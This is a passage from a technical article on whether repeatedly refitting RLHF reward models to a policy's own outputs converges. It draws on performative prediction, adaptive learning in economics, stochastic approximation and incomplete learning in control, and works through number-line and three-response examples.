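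*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) warns of a similar trade-off in general. A developer can push ρ below 1 by regularising the model more strongly, but this may remove the equilibria worth reaching. In the example, shrinking every fitted slope to a quarter of its value makes a loop with κ = 2 behave like one with κ = 0.5. The loop then converges, but to 1/3 instead of 2/3.

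Convergence doesn't guarantee improvement from round to round either. With κ = 0.5, the policy after round 1 has a mean of 0.5, and its average true reward is about 0.1 higher than the stable point's. The stable point is better only if we subtract the KL penalty from the reward.

Label noise prevents the loop from settling exactly. If each fitted slope has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the policy's mean keeps varying around the stable point, with standard deviation κσ/√(1 − κ²). This is 0.58σ for κ = 0.5 but 3σ for κ = 0.95, so a loop close to the threshold converges slowly and also amplifies the noise. For finite samples in general, Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence to a small region around the stable model. Their result requires that ρ is below ½ and that the number of samples per round grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, which would be far too many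 for text.

### Do language models meet the condition?

Wolf and colleagues doubt that the theorem's conditions hold. They trained their policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and argue that small changes in the reward model can lead to large changes in the best policy. There is therefore generally no useful bound on how much the data changes when the reward model changes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee linear convergence.

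For the exact policy update, this claim is slightly too strong. If rewards are bounded and change smoothly with θ, the sensitivity is finite for any positive β, but it may be very large. At Wolf and colleagues' usual β of 0.0001, a change of 0.001 in the reward gap between two responses multiplies the odds of choosing one over the other by about 22,000. With no penalty, the best policy always picks the highest-scoring response, so a tiny change in the scores can change which response it picks. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that optimising a misspecified reward may produce such discontinuous jumps.

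When training stops well short of the exact optimum, the covariance formula no longer gives the size of the sensitivity, which then depends on things such as the learning rate and the number of steps.

The loss may also lack the curvature that convergence requires. For a linear Bradley–Terry reward, the average curvature of the log loss is the Fisher information per comparison, so a policy whose outputs become less varied can remove this curvature. For a neural reward model, the loss isn't convex in the network's parameters, so the theorem gives no guarantee however large β is. The loop may still converge, but proving that would take a different argument.

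Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theory to policies. In their setting, deploying a policy changes both the rewards and the transitions (the probabilities of what happens after each action). A refitted reward model fits this setting because its rewards change in response to the policy.

Here too, stable and optimal policies can differ. In one of their examples, a policy chooses action A with probability q and action B otherwise. A then earns ½ − cq and B earns ½ + cq, where c is a small positive constant. Always choosing B is stable and earns ½. Choosing A a quarter of the time raises the average to ½ + c/8, but that policy isn't stable, because B earns more than A under the resulting rewards.

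Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if a quadratic penalty on how often the policy takes each action in each state is large enough relative to the sensitivity of the environment. As with the KL penalty, stronger regularisation makes the policy respond less. But the bound is very loose. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and fixed transitions, it requires a penalty about 7.6 million times the sensitivity of the reward.

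### Stability from a mixture of models

Once ρ exceeds 1, finding a stable model can be hard for any algorithm. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the problem is PPAD-complete when ρ is slightly above 1, even with a quadratic loss, data that shift linearly and parameters confined to a box. It is therefore as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which has no known efficient algorithm. The difficulty comes from having many parameters. With only one, as in the number-line example, a developer could find the stable point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

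Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by allowing a mixture of models. Each time the system collects data, it draws one model at random, and the data depend on that model. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data the mixture produces.

Such a mixture can exist even when no stable model does. In the example where every prediction leads to an outcome that makes it wrong, suppose the system tosses a coin to choose between predicting 0.49 and 0.51. The outcome is then equally likely to be 1 or 0, and the average squared loss is 0.26. The best single prediction for those outcomes, ½, would have a loss of 0.25, so the mixture is stable to within about 0.01.

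Farina and Perdomo show how to find stable mixtures with no-regret algorithms. Over many steps, the average loss of such an algorithm approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight, even if an adversary picks each data point after seeing the current model. Data that react to the model can't be worse than data picked by an adversary, so the proof needs no limit on sensitivity. After T steps, a mixture that gives equal weight to all T models is stable to within the total regret divided by T.

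For convex losses, gradient descent is a no-regret algorithm, and the gap shrinks as 1/√T. If the loss is strongly convex, refitting to all the data so far is also a no-regret algorithm, and the gap shrinks roughly as 1/T. For the log loss, a second-order method also achieves roughly 1/T, without the strong convexity that the original theorem required.

In the number-line example, the guarantee leads back to the stable point for every κ. The amount by which a mixture falls short of stability is proportional to

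(1 − (1 + κ)b̄)² + (1 + 2κ)Var(b)

where b̄ and Var(b) are the mean and variance of the slopes in the mixture. Both terms are small only if nearly all the slopes are close to the stable one, 1/(1 + κ). With κ = 2, a no-regret algorithm would therefore spend most of its time near the stable point, although retraining on the latest data alone moves away from it.

However, the general guarantee applies to the mixture of models, not to the last one. In RLHF, a developer would have to keep a separate policy for each reward model, including the early ones, and choose among them at random. The method may also need a great many deployments, each of which requires training a policy and collecting new judgements.

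In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the number of deployments needed. Their algorithm repeatedly deploys a model, measures the average gradient of the loss on the resulting data, and uses that gradient to rule out a large part of the remaining parameter space. For k parameters and a stability gap of at most δ, it needs about k × log(1/δ) deployments and k/δ² samples in total, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. If the loss is strongly convex, k/δ samples are enough. They also prove that when δ is below 1/k, no algorithm can use substantially fewer deployments in the worst case.

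RLHF would still need many deployments. Ignoring the constants, a linear reward on 4,096 features would need about 28,000 deployments to reach a gap of 0.001. Bai and colleagues retrained roughly weekly for about five weeks.

If ρ is at most 1, the developer can replace the mixture with a single model by averaging the parameters of the models that the algorithm returns. The averaged model is stable to the same accuracy. This works even at ρ = 1, where ordinary retraining can cycle forever, and the number of deployments doesn't increase as ρ approaches 1 from below.

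Both methods need a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss for which every mixture has a stability gap of at least ¼, so randomising can't guarantee stability for neural reward models in general.

Randomising also achieves less when a policy changes its environment's transitions. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) distinguishes local stability, in which no small change to the policies would improve the average reward, from global stability, in which no other policy would do better. Mixtures of policies can reach local stability without any bound on sensitivity, but he gives an example in which every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount. When the transitions vary only within a limited range, his algorithm gets close to global stability but leaves a gap. He proves that some gap is unavoidable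 if the learner sees only trajectories from its own policies.

This obstacle shouldn't arise when a policy writes a single response to a prompt. Each step appends a token to the text whatever the policy is, so only the reward changes in response to the policy. The obstacle could arise in long conversations if people began to answer the same message differently as they got used to the assistant.

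## How fast does the reward model converge when old and new data are pooled?

Refitting to all the comparisons collected so far is one of the no-regret methods that Farina and Perdomo analysed. Their guarantee covers a random mixture of all the reward models, but a developer normally wants to use only the latest one. In the 1980s, economists studied whether the latest model converges when the models are forecasts, in research they call adaptive learning. People forecast a price, act on the forecast and so help to set the price, then add that price to the data for their next forecast.

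### A market that learns from its own prices

In *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, Moll (2024) revisits John Muth's 1961 model of a market in which suppliers decide how much to produce before they know the price. If they expect a high price, they produce more, which pushes the price down. Suppose the price is always 30 minus twice the forecast. Then only a forecast of 10 comes true.

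Suppliers who start by expecting 9 get a price of 12. If they always expect the last price to repeat, the next two prices are 6 and 18, and the swings keep growing. If they instead expect the average of all past prices, their next forecasts are 12, 9 and 10, and the price then stays at 10.

Averaging doesn't make every kind of feedback converge. In 1982 Margaret Bray studied a market where the price is a + b × forecast, plus noise, and people forecast with the average of past prices. In *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models* (1989), Marcet and Sargent prove that the forecast converges to the self-fulfilling one if b is below 1, and has zero probability of doing so if b is above 1. In the example above, b is −2. QuantEcon's online lecture *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models* simulates the market with b = 1.4. A forecast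 that is 1 above the self-fulfilling one then raises the price by 1.4, so the new price moves the average further away.

### From repeated fits to a differential equation

Let w be the current belief, and let T(w) be the belief that best fits the data people generate by acting on w. For a reward model, w is its parameters, and T(w) is the parameters that best fit the outputs of a policy trained on w. A stable point satisfies T(w) = w. The feedback slope is the derivative T′. With several parameters, T′ is a matrix, and its eigenvalues replace the slope.

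If every round adds the same number of equally informative comparisons, least squares on the pooled data gives the average of the separate fits. Adding one more round changes the average by

w_t = w_{t−1} + (T(w_{t−1}) − w_{t−1} + noise)/t

This is the simplest case of recursive least squares, which updates a fit without going back to the old data. The step size, 1/t, is the new round's share of the pool. The general version also keeps a running measure of how much the features vary, so that rounds with more varied data get more weight.

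As t grows, w changes so little from one round to the next that the noise averages out before w has moved far. The path then follows the differential equation

dw/dτ = T(w) − w

Here τ is the sum of the step sizes, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, which grows like the logarithm of t. It is 2.9 after 10 rounds, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000, so each tenfold increase in rounds adds only about 2.3 to τ.

Near a stable point, an error along a direction with eigenvalue λ changes in proportion to e^{−(1−λ)τ}. It shrinks if the real part of λ is below 1, a condition economists call expectational stability, or E-stability. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model*, Chen, Joseph and colleagues (2023) credit George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja with showing that E-stability is closely connected to the convergence of least-squares learning.

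The contraction condition for retraining on only the latest data limits the size of the feedback, whether positive or negative, while E-stability limits only positive feedback. For example, a slope of −2 satisfies E-stability, even though retraining on only the latest data would overshoot by more each time. Marcet and Sargent note this difference in a footnote.

### What the proof requires

The recursion belongs to a wider class of methods called stochastic approximation, which take small steps based on noisy measurements. Moll notes that reinforcement learning algorithms belong to the same class. *Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2022) uses the two standard conditions on the step sizes:

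- Their sum must be infinite, so that the estimate can reach the stable point from any distance.
- The sum of their squares must be finite, so that the total effect of the noise stays bounded.

Steps of 1/t meet both conditions. Steps of 1/t² add up to only 1.64, so the estimate could stop short of the stable point.

Marcet and Sargent also assume that T is smooth and has a single fixed point, that the noise is independent over time, and that the features still vary in every direction at the stable point. If the policy's outputs lose that variety, learning may stall. The estimates must also keep returning to a region from which the differential equation leads to the stable point. A "projection facility" can ensure this by moving an estimate back inside a chosen region whenever it leaves. However, the estimate may get stuck at the region's boundary if the differential equation points outwards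 there.

Under the basic regularity conditions, the estimate can converge inside the region only to a fixed point of T. Pooling therefore changes the path the estimate takes but doesn't add new stable points. If T′ has an eigenvalue with real part above 1 at a fixed point, the estimate converges to that point with probability zero.

### How much of this applies to reward models?

The local stability condition also applies to a linear Bradley–Terry reward if the policy always responds to a given reward model in the same way. Near a stable point, the log loss is approximately quadratic, and the pooled fit follows the same recursion as least squares. The match requires informative comparisons in every direction, a fixed reference policy and a complete policy update in each round. The global results don't apply as directly, because the log loss isn't quadratic far from the stable point.

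The theory applies to neural reward models only by analogy. Two refits on the same data can produce different models, so T may not be a well-defined function. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that without convexity, one can expect convergence only to points where the gradient is small, not to an exactly stable point.

Chen and colleagues simulated a household learning how to spend and save under different government policies. In some policy regimes, a household trained by deep reinforcement learning could learn the equilibrium, but a least-squares forecaster couldn't. They attribute this to the household's maximising its long-run utility instead of following the linearised dynamics. A reward model has no such objective, so the result isn't evidence that a neural reward model would converge, but it is a reason for caution about applying E-stability to neural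 networks.

Language models that train repeatedly on their own output offer another parallel. They can degenerate, but *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* cites work showing that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise them. However, those models learn to imitate the text, whereas a reward model learns from people's judgements of it. More direct evidence comes from Wolf and colleagues, who found that pooling helped in experiments with repeated RLHF.

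Another difference is that the theorems describe what happens as the number of rounds, t, goes to infinity, while RLHF projects may have only a handful. When there are few rounds, early behaviour and the size of the first dataset matter more than the eventual rate of convergence.

### The number line with pooled data

In the number-line example, the true reward is y − y²/2, and a straight-line reward with slope w gives the policy a mean of κw. The best-fitting slope for the policy's outputs is T(w) = 1 − κw. When κ = 2, the feedback slope is −2 and the stable slope is 1/3.

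| Fit | Slope from latest data | Slope from pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | −5 | 1/3 |

The pooled fit reaches the stable slope of 1/3 in round three and stays there. The first policy overshoots, so the fit to its outputs has a slope of −1. Averaging this with the original slope of 1 gives 0, which returns the policy to its starting point. The next fit therefore has a slope of 1 again, and the three slopes average 1/3. The pooled slope reaches the stable value exactly only because κ happens to be a whole number, but without noise it converges for every positive κ.

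Pooling therefore lets the policy's mean settle more than halfway to the best output at y = 1, which retraining on the latest data alone could never do. With κ = 9, the stable mean is 0.9, but the mean goes to −113 in round four and 114 in round five before it settles in round ten. A developer who saw only the first five rounds would conclude that the loop was diverging, and the straight-line reward would probably break down long before the policy had moved that far.

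Keeping only the last few rounds gives partial protection. If the fit weights the last n rounds equally, this loop converges for any κ below n. For more general problems, *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves a smaller gain. Its guarantee is strongest when the model averages two rounds, which allows a third more sensitivity than using the latest round alone. Averaging more than five rounds gives a weaker guarantee than not averaging. The proof must cover feedback in any direction, while the number-line result assumes negative feedback.

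### When pooling is slow

Now suppose the true reward is y + cy²/2, with c positive, so that raters reward each further step more than the last. A steeper fitted line moves the policy to where the true reward is steeper, so the next fitted line is steeper too. This gives T(w) = 1 + cκw. With cκ = 0.8, the first fitted slope is 1 and the stable slope is 5.

Both methods converge here, but pooling is much slower. Retraining on the latest data multiplies the slope's distance from its stable value by 0.8 each round, and the slope reaches about 4.5 after 10 rounds. With pooling, the slope reaches about 2.3 after 10 rounds, 3.3 after 100 and 3.9 after 1,000. It would take about 47,000 rounds to reach 4.5.

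This follows from the recursion, in which round t multiplies the error by 1 − (1 − λ)/t, where λ is the feedback slope. Over many rounds, the error shrinks in proportion to t^{−(1−λ)}. For λ = 0.8 the exponent is −0.2, so halving the error takes 32 times as many rounds. The early data stay in the pool and keep pulling the policy back towards where it was when it produced them.

A large initial dataset makes this worse because it acts like many earlier rounds. Bai and colleagues' weekly rounds supplied 22,000 of their 118,000 comparisons. If those had come in five equal rounds and the rest had all come from the starting policy, the initial data would count as about 22 rounds. In the example with λ = 0.8, the five later rounds would then move the pooled slope only from 1 to 1.16.

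Small changes between rounds are also poor evidence of convergence. In round 100 of the same example, pooling moves the slope by only 0.003, although the slope is still 1.7 below its stable value. If cκ were 1.2, the loop would diverge even with pooling, but so slowly that the slope would be only about 8.7 after 100 rounds. Retraining on only the latest data would push it above 400 million in the same number of rounds.

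### The threshold at one half

With noisy labels, the error has two parts. The effect of the starting point shrinks like t^{−(1−λ)}, and averaging reduces the noise no faster than 1/√t. The slower of the two determines the overall rate, so the threshold is λ = ½.

Zhang (2016), in *Central Limit Theorems of a Recursive Stochastic Algorithm*, gives the exact results for steps of 1/t, which he applies to clinical trials that change how they assign patients as results come in. They assume that the estimate does converge, and λ stands for the largest real part among the eigenvalues of T′:

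- If λ is below ½, the error shrinks like 1/√t.
- If λ equals ½, the error is larger than 1/√t by a factor that grows with log t.
- If λ is between ½ and 1, the error shrinks like t^{−(1−λ)}, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor.

For a single parameter with slope λ below ½, the standard deviation of the error is approximately σ/√((1 − 2λ)t), where σ is the noise in one round's fit. Without feedback, it is σ/√t. A slope of 0.4 makes the standard deviation 2.2 times as large as it is without feedback. A slope of −2 makes it 0.45 times as large, because negative feedback corrects part of each mistake.

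Above ½, random errors in the first few rounds fade as slowly as the effect of the starting point. Two developers using the same raters and method could therefore have noticeably different reward models for a long time because their early labels happened to differ.

The slow case arises easily. QuantEcon's three stable one-parameter simulations with feedback have slopes of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.72, so their errors shrink like t^{−0.4}, t^{−0.3} and t^{−0.28}. Its investment model, in which firms learn how the industry's total capital changes over time, is an example of the fast case, because the eigenvalues of T′ at the equilibrium are about −0.28 and −0.36.

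Pooling therefore slows convergence only a little when the feedback is negative, but a lot when it is positive and strong. In the simple example, diminishing returns produce negative feedback, as when raters prefer longer answers only up to a point. If feedback in RLHF is usually negative, pooling is a sensible default, but we can't tell the sign of the feedback from the form of the algorithm.

A developer could estimate the stable slope by fitting each round separately. In the example with λ = 0.8, data from the reference policy, which has a slope of 0, gives a fitted slope of 1, and data from the policy trained on a slope of 1 gives a fitted slope of 1.8. The fitted slope rises by 0.8 when the policy's slope rises by 1, so two rounds are enough to estimate a stable slope of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. This shortcut would be much less reliable with noisy fits or thousands of parameters.

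### Taking larger steps

The threshold at λ = ½ applies to steps of 1/t. With steps of about c/t, the effect of the starting point fades like t^{−c(1−λ)}, so any c above 1/(2(1 − λ)) restores the 1/√t rate. For λ = 0.8, c has to exceed 2.5. Larger steps give recent rounds more weight. For example, weighting each round in proportion to its number corresponds to c = 2.

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves a similar result for a method called greedy deploy, which observes one data point, takes one gradient step and deploys the new model immediately. Its step sizes are larger when the contraction constant ρ is closer to 1. At ρ = 0.8, they are eventually five times as large as they would be without feedback. With these step sizes, the expected squared error falls like 1/t for every ρ below 1, so the error falls like 1/√t. But choosing them requires an estimate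 of ρ, and each deployment in RLHF would require training a policy.

The developer can also let the steps shrink more slowly than 1/t, for example like 1/t^0.7, which still meets both conditions on step sizes. The noise in the latest estimate then fades more slowly, but averaging the estimates over time can remove much of it. *Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Distributions* proves that this average is asymptotically normal, with an error that shrinks like 1/√t. The developer can choose this schedule without knowing λ.

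### Forgetting old data

If the step size stays constant at α, the fit never stops responding to new data. It forgets old data exponentially, since each round multiplies the weight of everything before it by 1 − α. Retraining on the latest data alone is the case α = 1. With one parameter, each round multiplies the error by

1 − α(1 − λ)

The loop converges on average if this factor lies between −1 and 1. For λ = −2, it converges with any α below 2/3. For λ = 0.8, it converges with every α up to 1, and faster when α is larger.

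With a constant step size α, however, the noise never averages out. Christopeit and Massmann, in *Strong consistency of the least squares estimator in regression models*, relate constant-step learning to autoregressive processes, in which each value is a multiple of the previous one plus new noise. For small α, the estimates vary around the stable point with a standard deviation of about σ√(α/(2(1 − λ))), so dividing α by four halves the standard deviation but makes learning about four times slower.

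The next table compares the schedules. The first three columns of numbers give the slope in the example with λ = 0.8 and a stable value of 5, calculated without noise from a first fit of 1. The fourth gives the remaining noise in that example, and the last describes the example with λ = −2.

| Method | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | Remaining noise | With λ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
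| Latest data only | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.67σ | Diverges |
| Constant step of ½ | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.15σ | Converges |
| Steps of 1/t^0.7 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5.0 | Fades | Converges |
| Rounds weighted by number | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.6 | Fades | Exact in round 5 |
| Equal pooling | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 | Fades | Exact in round 3 |

For a project with ten rounds or fewer, a constant step of ½ looks like a good choice in both examples. It removes the divergence when the feedback is negative and gets much closer to convergence than equal pooling when the feedback is positive. It also adds noise, which a developer can reduce by collecting more labels per round.

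Forgetting carries another risk when the outputs lose variety. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, study this risk in engineering, where suitable weights for old data are typically between 0.99 and 0.9999 per observation. In one of their examples, the input signal varies for 2,500 steps and then becomes constant. The new data contain no information about one direction of the parameters, and forgetting shrinks the old information about that direction towards zero, whereas without forgetting it would be kept.

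A reward model could lose information in the same way about responses that the policy no longer writes. With a constant step of ½, ten rounds would reduce the weight of the old comparisons to about 0.1% of its original value. Goel and colleagues address this by forgetting only in the directions in which new data arrive. An RLHF version would reduce the weight of old comparisons only where new ones can replace them, but the method is for linear least squares and would need adapting to a neural reward model.

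### Letting the reward model learn faster than the policy

With pooling, the reward model changes slowly and the policy adapts fully to it in each round. A developer can also reverse the speeds by refitting the reward model completely on the latest outputs and moving the policy only part of the way towards its new optimum. Theorists call these two-timescale schemes, because the faster learner can settle before the slower one has moved far.

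In the original number-line example, refitting on the outputs of a policy with mean m gives a new optimum with mean κ(1 − m). If the policy moves a fraction α of the way there, its next mean is

m + α(κ(1 − m) − m)

With κ = 2 and α = ¼, the mean goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.625 and 0.656, approaching the stable value of 2/3. Full policy updates would have diverged. The reward model also stays accurate near the policy's current outputs, because no old comparisons affect the fit. But the developer has to collect enough new labels for a complete refit in each round. With a constant α, label noise also keeps the policy fluctuating, here with a standard deviation of about 0.52σ.

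Stopping policy training early is a rough way to take partial steps. Penalising the policy only for moving away from the previous round's policy also limits each step, but it changes where the policy converges. If a slope of w then moves the mean by κ′w, the next mean is m + κ′(1 − m). For κ′ below 2 the mean converges to 1, the best output, because no penalty keeps the policy near the original reference and the mean stops moving only where the fitted slope is zero.

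Whichever learner is slower, the condition near the stable point is still that the eigenvalues of T′ have real parts below 1. With several parameters, stability can also depend on how large the gap in speed is. Suppose two reward weights affect each other so that the eigenvalues of T′ are 0.5 + 10i and 0.5 − 10i. Both real parts are below 1, so the loop is stable if one learner is much faster than the other. But if the reward model and the policy both learn continuously at the same speed, the weights spiral outwards, and stability requires one learner to be about 200 times as fast as the other. Christiano and colleagues trained both at once, so their system had no built-in gap in speed.

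## Why can learning stall near the starting policy?

The results on pooled data assume that every round brings informative comparisons in every direction. A policy trained on the current reward model may instead keep writing similar responses. Refitting then barely changes the reward, and the loop appears to have converged even though better responses remain untried.

Learning can stall near the starting policy because of incomplete learning, in which an estimate converges to a wrong value because decisions based on it stop producing informative data. Economists and control theorists studied this problem long before RLHF existed. Learning can also stall because the reward model gives the policy's usual outputs nearly the same score, or because those outputs have lost their variety. These problems have similar symptoms, so a developer needs several measurements to tell them apart.

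### Sellers and controllers that stop learning

*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a seller who doesn't know how well a product sells at each of several prices. This is a bandit problem (named after slot machines), where each choice reveals only its own result. If the seller always charges the price with the best average so far, a run of bad luck can make the seller abandon the better price permanently, because a price that isn't charged produces no new sales figures.

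Rothschild's seller plans ahead and weighs the value of experiments. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) recounts that even this optimal seller may never identify the best price. The seller values future profits less than present ones, so after enough bad luck, another experiment costs more now than it is expected to earn later.

Harrison and colleagues show how learning can stop when a seller can charge any price in a range. In one example, the seller doesn't know whether the chance of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both lines give a 50% chance at a price of 1, so sales at that price can't distinguish them. The best price is 0.78 if demand follows the steeper line and 1.33 if it follows the flatter one. A seller who puts a probability of two thirds on the flatter line, and wants the most revenue from the next customer, charges exactly 1.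 The seller's belief then never changes, and revenue stays below its maximum, by 6% if the flatter line is true and 8% if the steeper one is. Harrison and colleagues also show that prices can converge to such a point even if they start elsewhere.

Control theorists had a similar problem with certainty equivalence, a rule that treats the latest estimate as if it were certainly right. The controller estimates how a system responds, chooses the best input for that estimate, observes the result and estimates again. Simulations by Anderson and Taylor in 1976 suggested that this procedure eventually finds the right parameters. That same year, Taylor found in *Methods of Efficient Parameter Estimation in Control Problems* that several well-known control rules produce estimates whose variance falls extremely slowly. Lai and Robbins (1982) disproved Anderson and Taylor's conjecture in *Iterated least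 squares in multiperiod control*, with an example in which the input can reach the edge of its allowed range and stay there. *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* cites a related failure in systems whose parameters come from a known finite list, where least squares can settle on the wrong entry.

The policy update in RLHF is also a certainty-equivalence rule. It optimises the fitted reward without accounting for its uncertainty. The KL penalty discourages moving away from the reference policy, whether or not the reward is uncertain where the policy moves.

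### How an estimate gets stuck

The edge of the allowed range turns out not to matter. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, prove that learning can also stop in the middle of an unlimited range. In their basic model, a decision maker picks a control x and observes

y = θx + noise

where θ is unknown. After each observation, least squares gives a new estimate θ̂, and a fixed rule turns it into the next control. A control of 0 is uninformative, because y is then pure noise whatever θ is.

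Keskin and Zeevi's first example has θ = 2.5, noise with a standard deviation of 3, a first control of 1 and the rule x = θ̂ − 1, so the correct control is 1.5. If the estimate ever equals 1, the control is 0, the next observation doesn't change the estimate, and it stays at 1 forever. They simulated 2,000 runs of 10,000 periods each. The estimate converged to 1 in 20% of the runs, and in those runs it was still there after 30,000 periods.

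An estimate is unlikely to hit 1 exactly, so something must draw it there. Keskin and Zeevi describe a vicious circle: a control near 0 produces weak data, which slows learning and keeps the control near 0. The algebra of their example shows how strong the pull is. If J is the sum of the squared controls so far, least squares gives

next x = x × (1 + (noise + x(2.5 − θ̂))/J)

Noise therefore multiplies the control instead of adding to it. When J is 10, noise typically changes x by about 30% a period. A 30% rise followed by a 30% fall leaves 91% of x, and on a typical path noise alone shrinks x by about 5% a period. The other term pulls the estimate towards the truth, but at x = 0.1 it adds back only 1.4%. A small x adds almost nothing to J, so the shrinking doesn't slow down.

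The 31% of runs that begin with an estimate below 1 are especially likely to stall. Their controls are negative, so the estimate has to pass 1 to reach 2.5, and the data become less informative as it approaches 1. Only a large random jump can take it past 1, and such a jump becomes unlikely once J has grown.

Keskin and Zeevi prove that the estimate in this model converges to the truth if J grows without limit and to the uninformative value if J stays finite. Convergence to the uninformative value has a positive probability whenever the true θ differs from that value and the control rule rises or falls with θ̂ at a rate within fixed positive bounds. If the range of possible estimates excludes the uninformative value, the estimate converges to the truth with probability one.

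Changes in θ don't always keep runs from getting stuck. When θ moved up and down between 2.5 and 4.5, 20% of runs still got stuck, and when it followed a random walk, about 45% did. Steady drift away from 1 strengthened the data, and more than 96% of runs tracked θ.

The theorem also covers some non-linear responses, including increasing functions of θx whose slope stays within positive bounds. The Bradley–Terry formula is an increasing function of the reward gap, but its slope approaches zero for large gaps, and a rater's choice between two responses doesn't have the continuous noise that the proof assumes. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to reward models, though its mechanism does. The same mechanism explains why the number-line example never stalled, because its policy kept the same variance wherever its mean went, so its outputs always revealed the slope.

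### Limiting the memory

Keskin and Zeevi's remedy leaves the control rule alone and changes the data that the estimate uses. The decision maker holds each control fixed for a while, then estimates θ from that period's observations only. The number of observations is at least

ν log(t)/x²

where t is the total number of observations by the end of the period and ν is a constant. A control of 0.1 therefore needs more than 100 times as many observations as a control of 1. Each estimate then has a standard error of about 3/√(ν log t) in the example, however close the control was to 0, and old data can't hold the estimate in place. Keskin and Zeevi prove that the estimate then has zero probability of converging to the uninformative value when θ is fixed elsewhere.

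In their simulation of the method, with ν = 250, more than 95% of runs ended within 5% of the true θ. But these runs also began with 200 observations at a control of 1, which put the first estimate within about 0.2 of the true value. The original runs began with a single observation. Starting with 200 observations would probably have prevented most of the failures even without the method.

Waiting for enough information can also take many observations. With ν = 250, a control of 0.1 would require more than 300,000 before the next change. The equivalent in RLHF would be to keep labeling outputs from a policy that rarely produces different ones, until enough informative pairs have accumulated. Discarding old comparisons without first waiting would carry the risks of forgetting.

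### When learning takes care of itself

Sometimes decisions vary enough to learn from without deliberate experiments. In *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Finite Inventories*, den Boer and Zwart consider a hotel that sells a limited number of rooms over a limited number of days. The best price depends on how many rooms and days remain, so it keeps changing, and these changes reveal how demand responds to price.

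den Boer and Zwart prove that a manager who follows certainty equivalence, with an occasional small adjustment to guarantee some variation, learns the demand parameters. After T seasons, the total revenue lost through imperfect knowledge grows no faster than log²(T). With unlimited stock, no policy can guarantee growth slower than √T.

The proof assumes at most one sale per period and requires more than one room but fewer rooms than selling periods. If there are at least as many rooms as periods, rooms never become scarce, so the best price stays constant and the manager again has to experiment. Learning gets worse as the number of rooms approaches the number of periods. In simulations with ten periods per season, a manager with two rooms lost 3.6% of the attainable revenue over 100 seasons, while one with nine rooms lost 15.7%.

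In RLHF, variety arises naturally because prompts differ and the policy samples its responses at random. Labels on one prompt can also correct the reward model's scores on another. But if the policy's two responses to each prompt are nearly the same, more varied prompts don't help.

Without variety in its actions, a learner can keep a bad initial guess forever. Szpruch, Treetanthiploet and Zhang (2021), in *Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models*, describe a controller with two levers, both of which affect the system. If it initially estimates that one lever has no effect, the best plan under that estimate is not to use it. The controller then gets no data on that lever's effect, so its estimate stays at zero even without bad luck.

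### A response that the first batch misses

The same thing can happen to a response that is absent from a reward model's training data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each with its own score in the reward model, and β is 0.25.

| Response | True reward | Reference policy | Ideal policy | After missing C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60.0% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| B | 1 | 39.9% | 11.8% | 97.3% |
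| C | 3 | 0.1% | 87.9% | 0.0045% |

The ideal policy results from applying the exact update with the true rewards. This update multiplies C's reference probability by exp(3/0.25), or about 163,000, before rescaling, which raises C from 0.1% of responses to 88%.

A first batch of 1,000 pairs contains 2,000 responses, so the chance that C never appears is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5%. In that case, the comparisons provide information about the gap between A and B but not about C. If unseen responses keep a default score of 0, the same as A's, the update makes B more likely and cuts C to about 1 response in 22,400. With two responses per pair, C then takes about 11,200 pairs to appear on average.

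At 1,000 pairs per round, that is about 11 rounds with few visible signs of a problem. The average true reward rises from 0.40 to 0.97 after the first update, and the reward model correctly predicts the choices between A and B. Refitting on new pairs confirms both scores. However, the ideal policy would earn an average true reward of 2.75.

When C appears, it will usually be compared with B, and raters will choose C 88% of the time. A reward model that gives C its own score can then raise that score quickly. But if C loses its first comparison, the next fit may lower its score and delay the next time it appears.

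The length of the stall depends on the KL penalty. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of β, again with a first batch that misses C.

| β | Ideal share of C | Share of C after the first update | Average pairs until C appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1 in 1,700 | 840 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1 in 3,500 | 1,800 |
| 0.25 | 88% | 1 in 22,400 | 11,200 |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 1 in 8.8 million | 4.4 million |

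With a smaller β, the gain from finding C is larger, but C is much harder to find. With β = 1, C soon appears, but the penalty keeps C's share at 1.2% even when C's score is correct. A policy that stays near the reference policy may therefore have reached its proper target.

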